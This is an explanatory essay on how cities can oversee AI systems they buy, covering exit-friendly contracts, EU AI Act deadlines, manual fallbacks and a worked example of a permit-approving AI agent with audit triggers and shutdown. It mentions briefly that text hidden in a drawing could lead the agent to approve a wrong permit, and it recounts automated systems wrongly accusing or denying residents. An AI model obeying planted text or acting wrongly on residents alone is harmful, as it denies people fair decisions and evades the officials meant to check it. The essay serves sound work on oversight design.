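A register has more force when leaving a system out has consequences. EU rules that have yet to take effect bar public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that systems for critical infrastructure are an exception and go on national registers instead.

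### Contracts that a city can leave

A good contract can make it easier for a city to leave its supplier if it later wants to. It can require the supplier to hand over all records every month in an open format, including the links between them. It can also limit price rises to inflation, set an expiry date and let the city's auditors inspect the system. Suppliers may charge more for these terms, and someone at the city has to check that the exported files open.

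Small cities rarely have a lawyer who knows what to ask for when buying AI. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies that San José started in 2023, shares free templates. They include a fact sheet on which the supplier states what its system was trained on, how accurate it is and where it fails, and a set of standard terms that a city can attach to its contract. Amsterdam drew up standard clauses for buying algorithms, and the EU's model clauses later built on them. Many agencies have joined the GovAI Coalition, but that does not show that their contracts improved. A fact sheet also depends on the city being able to refuse a supplier that leaves it blank, and many of the reviewers Johnson and colleagues interviewed did not have that power.

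The EU's Data Act goes further because it binds suppliers whether or not a city negotiated well. Since September 2025, a customer of a cloud service can leave with at most two months' notice. The supplier must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. It must also let the customer export its data. The supplier may charge for its own switching costs until January 12, 2027, and nothing after that.

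These rules address only part of lock-in. They do not cover software that runs on the city's own computers, and they apply only in part to services built mainly for one customer. Suppliers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Exports do not include rules that exist only in the supplier's code, and the city must still retrain its staff. The rules are also too new to have much of a track record. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switched each year, though some of the others were presumably satisfied with their supplier.

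The other clauses also have limits. Audit access would have done little for the Arkansas agency that could not understand its own home-care algorithm, because nobody there could have carried out the audit. An expiry date would have spared Chicago most of its 75-year parking lease, but Denver's mayor extended the Flock contract past its expiry date without a vote, because a no-charge extension did not require one.

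A rehearsed switch tests all of this at once. Each year the city tries to run a month of records on another supplier's system, or has its staff process them by hand. If the records are unusable, the city finds out while the current system still works. Few cities seem to do this, probably because it costs money every year and shows a benefit only when something goes wrong.

### Approval before purchase, and a human alternative

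An elected council can consent on residents' behalf only if the city seeks its approval before buying a system. Oakland's ordinance requires this for surveillance technology. Whether a purchase needs a council vote should depend on what the system does to people rather than on its price, which is the test Denver uses.

Voters can also weaken such rules. Since 2019, San Francisco has required its elected supervisors to approve surveillance technology, but in March 2024 voters passed a measure that lets the police use new technology for up to a year before getting approval. Anyone who values consent has to accept that residents may vote for less protection.

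*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes giving standing groups of residents a role in systems that rate or depict public space. The groups would keep a record of which qualities the software can measure and which remain in dispute, and could recommend that the city pause a system or buy a different one. The Montréal software that rates streets may guide planning but not decisions about individuals or enforcement. The Montréal studies do not show that a city would obey a recommendation to pause a system.

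Where residents can opt out of an AI-run service, the human alternative has to be as good, with the same deadline and a clerk who can reach her own decision. A city should set staffing by how long people wait, not by how many still use the human channel. It can check whether the two channels are equal by sending the same 50 test applications through both and comparing the waits and decisions. Keeping enough clerks makes this one of the more expensive safeguards.

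### Manual control, staged rollout and drills

An appeals process cannot restore a failed water supply, so a city that automates infrastructure needs a fallback. This is a tested way of delivering the service when the AI system is off or broken.

The evidence for manual control is strong, though the clearest case comes from national infrastructure. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

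In May 2019, criminals locked the City of Baltimore's computers and demanded a ransom. The city put the total cost of the attack at about $18 million. Home sales stalled for nearly two weeks until officials set up a manual process for the paperwork. If they had practised that process beforehand, sales might have resumed within days.

Staged rollout means introducing a system, or a change to one, in a small area first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Portland, Oregon, declared an emergency after city systems went down. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages. A city that updates its traffic software at five junctions before the other 495 loses a few weeks, but it may find any fault while police officers can still direct the traffic by hand.

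A drill shows whether the fallback works. A drill with several hundred simulated requests would probably have exposed the queue that stranded Waymo's taxis in San Francisco. Drills take staff time, and switching off a working system can cause accidents, so a city should hold them in quiet periods and start with a small area.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties for cities, but the most important ones do not yet apply because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them.

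| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2, 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as benefits decisions | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2, 2026) |
| The same duties for unchanged older systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The last row leaves a large gap. A city that installs a benefits system in November 2027 will have until August 2030 to comply, provided nobody significantly changes the design. If a supplier has sold one copy before the December deadline, later copies of the unchanged model get the same grace period.

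The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, which covers how suppliers manage quality.

Software that decides whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes in this class checks on whether recipients are legitimately entitled, which may cover a model like Rotterdam's. The Commission excludes software that only pre-fills an application or forwards it to the right office. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* adds safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

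A city that uses a high-risk system will have to tell the people affected, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). Six months is short, since under Robodebt people were asked about earnings from five years earlier. The city must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

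A public body must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to describe how and how often the city will use the system, which groups it will affect and what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee it, and what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how it handles complaints. The city reports the results to a regulator. Infrastructure systems are exempt. Green's objection applies here too, because the article requires a description of human oversight but not evidence that this oversight catches mistakes.

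The high-risk examples don't include permits. The 2026 regulation cites biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications as an example of harm from AI systems outside the high-risk class. It now lets a city use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for such bias when strictly necessary, but doesn't require it to do so.

The EU's older data protection law fills some of the gap. It restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects, unless an exception applies, such as a national law that authorises them with safeguards. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A city that lets a score determine who gets help may therefore face the same restriction, even if an official signs the decision letter.

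In the United States, the rules on a city's own use of AI are mostly state and local, so a resident's protection depends heavily on where she lives. New York City requires disclosure, Oakland requires a council vote for surveillance technology, and since January 2026 Texas has required government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Federal policy sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, but only for federal agencies, which reported 445 such uses out of 3,611, according to Caputo.

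### A permit agent, worked through

Suppose a city buys an AI agent to handle permits for fences, decks, sheds and other small projects. The city receives 12,000 applications a year, or 48 each working day. In a trial, the city's examiners wrongly approved 1 in 100 of these projects, and the agent wrongly approved about the same share.

The city lets the agent approve applications alone but never refuse one. If the agent finds a problem, it sends the file to an examiner, who decides. It approves 9,600 files a year and sends 2,400 to examiners. The agent can read drawings and issue permits within this class, but it cannot change fees or bank details, so text hidden in a drawing could at worst get someone a permit for a shed that should not have been approved.

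Wrong approvals are now the main risk, and applicants who get one will not complain. Each month an examiner assesses 40 randomly chosen approved files without seeing the agent's reasoning. If three or more of the approvals were wrong, the agent loses its power to issue permits and can only advise until the city finds the cause. The chief building official can switch the agent off at any time without asking the supplier.

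If the agent's error rate stays at 1 percent, this trigger will go off by chance in fewer than 1 month in 100. If the rate rises to 10 percent, the trigger has a 78 percent chance of going off in the first month. At 5 percent the chance is only about a third, and a fault that affects only fences on corner plots would probably go undetected. So the city adds a second trigger, which stops approvals of a kind of project if three complaints about the same rule are upheld in a month.

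An applicant who is refused gets a letter that cites the clause and the measurement at issue. Another examiner hears her appeal within ten working days, free of charge. Neighbours can challenge approvals in the same way, and work under an existing permit continues during the challenge unless it is dangerous.

The contract runs for three years, and renewal needs a council vote whatever the price. The supplier delivers all records every month, raises prices no faster than inflation and charges no exit fee after the first year. It cannot add a rule without the city's written approval. It gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, and the city reruns 500 old files before accepting the change. Logs are kept for ten years because a badly built deck may take that long to collapse.

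Once a year the city turns the agent off for five days. Its four examiners can each process nine small files a day, or 36 in total, so the backlog grows by 12 a day and reaches a tolerable 60 by the end of the week. A month-long shutdown would bring it to about 240, so the city arranges in advance to borrow two examiners from a neighbour. That same week, staff load the latest export into another supplier's trial system.

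| Safeguard | Earlier failure it addresses | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot refuse | Michigan's software accused people of fraud alone | Partly, since investigators were also wrong 44 percent of the time |
| Trial with independently checked answers | New York's chatbot gave unlawful advice | Very likely |
| Complaints grouped by rule | Australia kept averaging incomes after losing at tribunals | Only if officials had acted on them |
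| Shutdown by a named official | New York's chatbot stayed online for nearly two years after the reporters' tests | Probably, if the official was free of the mayor |
| Expiry and a council vote | Chicago's 75-year lease and Denver's free extension | Denver's, yes; Chicago's council approved the lease |
| Written record of every rule | Colorado's software denied food stamps unlawfully | Probably, if a lawyer had read the record |
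| Annual drill | Indiana's new call-centre staff could not cope | It would have exposed the problem early |

The monthly check takes about 240 hours a year at half an hour a file, roughly an eighth of one examiner's time. The drill takes most of a week away from work on larger buildings. Both are modest demands on an office of this size. But the safeguards depend on officials who want to find mistakes, and a government as determined to recover money as Australia's was could have ignored every trigger.

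### The case for bans

If oversight often fails and officials can ignore triggers, a city may do better to ban some uses. A ban needs no technical staff to interpret it. It also applies before anyone depends on the system, unlike the Detroit council's vote on facial recognition. The case for a ban is strongest where a mistake is hard to undo, such as wrongly taking a child from her parents, and where the software would judge people on questions whose answers can't be checked.

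In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst, in *AI Localism in Practice*, count the ban among local efforts to answer concerns about surveillance and racial discrimination. The original wording made the city's own iPhones illegal because they unlock by recognising a face, so the supervisors amended it within the year. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times. A department with its own system would probably have run far more than the five known searches, so the ban seems to have reduced the practice without ending it.

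Bans also prevent any good the technology might do. The councilman who defended Detroit's system said that crime victims, who are also residents, wanted it. A narrower rule would forbid software to make certain decisions alone, such as removing a child or ending a family's housing, but still let it search records or point out a missed deadline. This would keep much of the benefit, but it relies on people exercising real judgment when they make those decisions, which Green doubts they do. A city that cannot show that its reviewers catch mistakes planted to test them has a good reason to prefer the full ban.

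### The case against heavy safeguards

Safeguards can also do harm by keeping a useful tool from people who need it. Flint's model found lead pipes that contractors missed after they stopped using it. Requiring a year-long assessment before the model was used would have left some families drinking water from lead pipes for longer. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check because it was biased, but the caseworkers whoitsreplaced it were also biased.

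Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real" because they allowed more time without reducing the demands. Caputo makes a related complaint about American agencies, where each procedure made particular decisions easier to review but together the procedures made government slower and harder to understand. He calls the resulting delay, expense and defensive paperwork a "scrutability tax".

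Many safeguards cost the same whatever the size of the contract, so small cities pay the most relative to what they spend on the system. A $50,000 assessment adds 5 percent to the price of a $1 million system and doubles the price of a $50,000 one. A town that can't afford the assessment may do without the tool, or its staff may quietly use a free one that nobody has assessed.

Even a small town can afford safeguards such as planted files and monthly exports, so dropping all safeguards would be a mistake. The use of more expensive ones should depend on what a wrong decision does to a resident, so a tool that translates parking notices does not need the same assessment as one that can stop a family's rent payments.

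Sharing the work of auditing would also help. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools to a set standard, and points out that one audit can often cover many decisions. Towns that buy the same permit agent could split the cost of testing it, though each would still have to check how its own staff use it.
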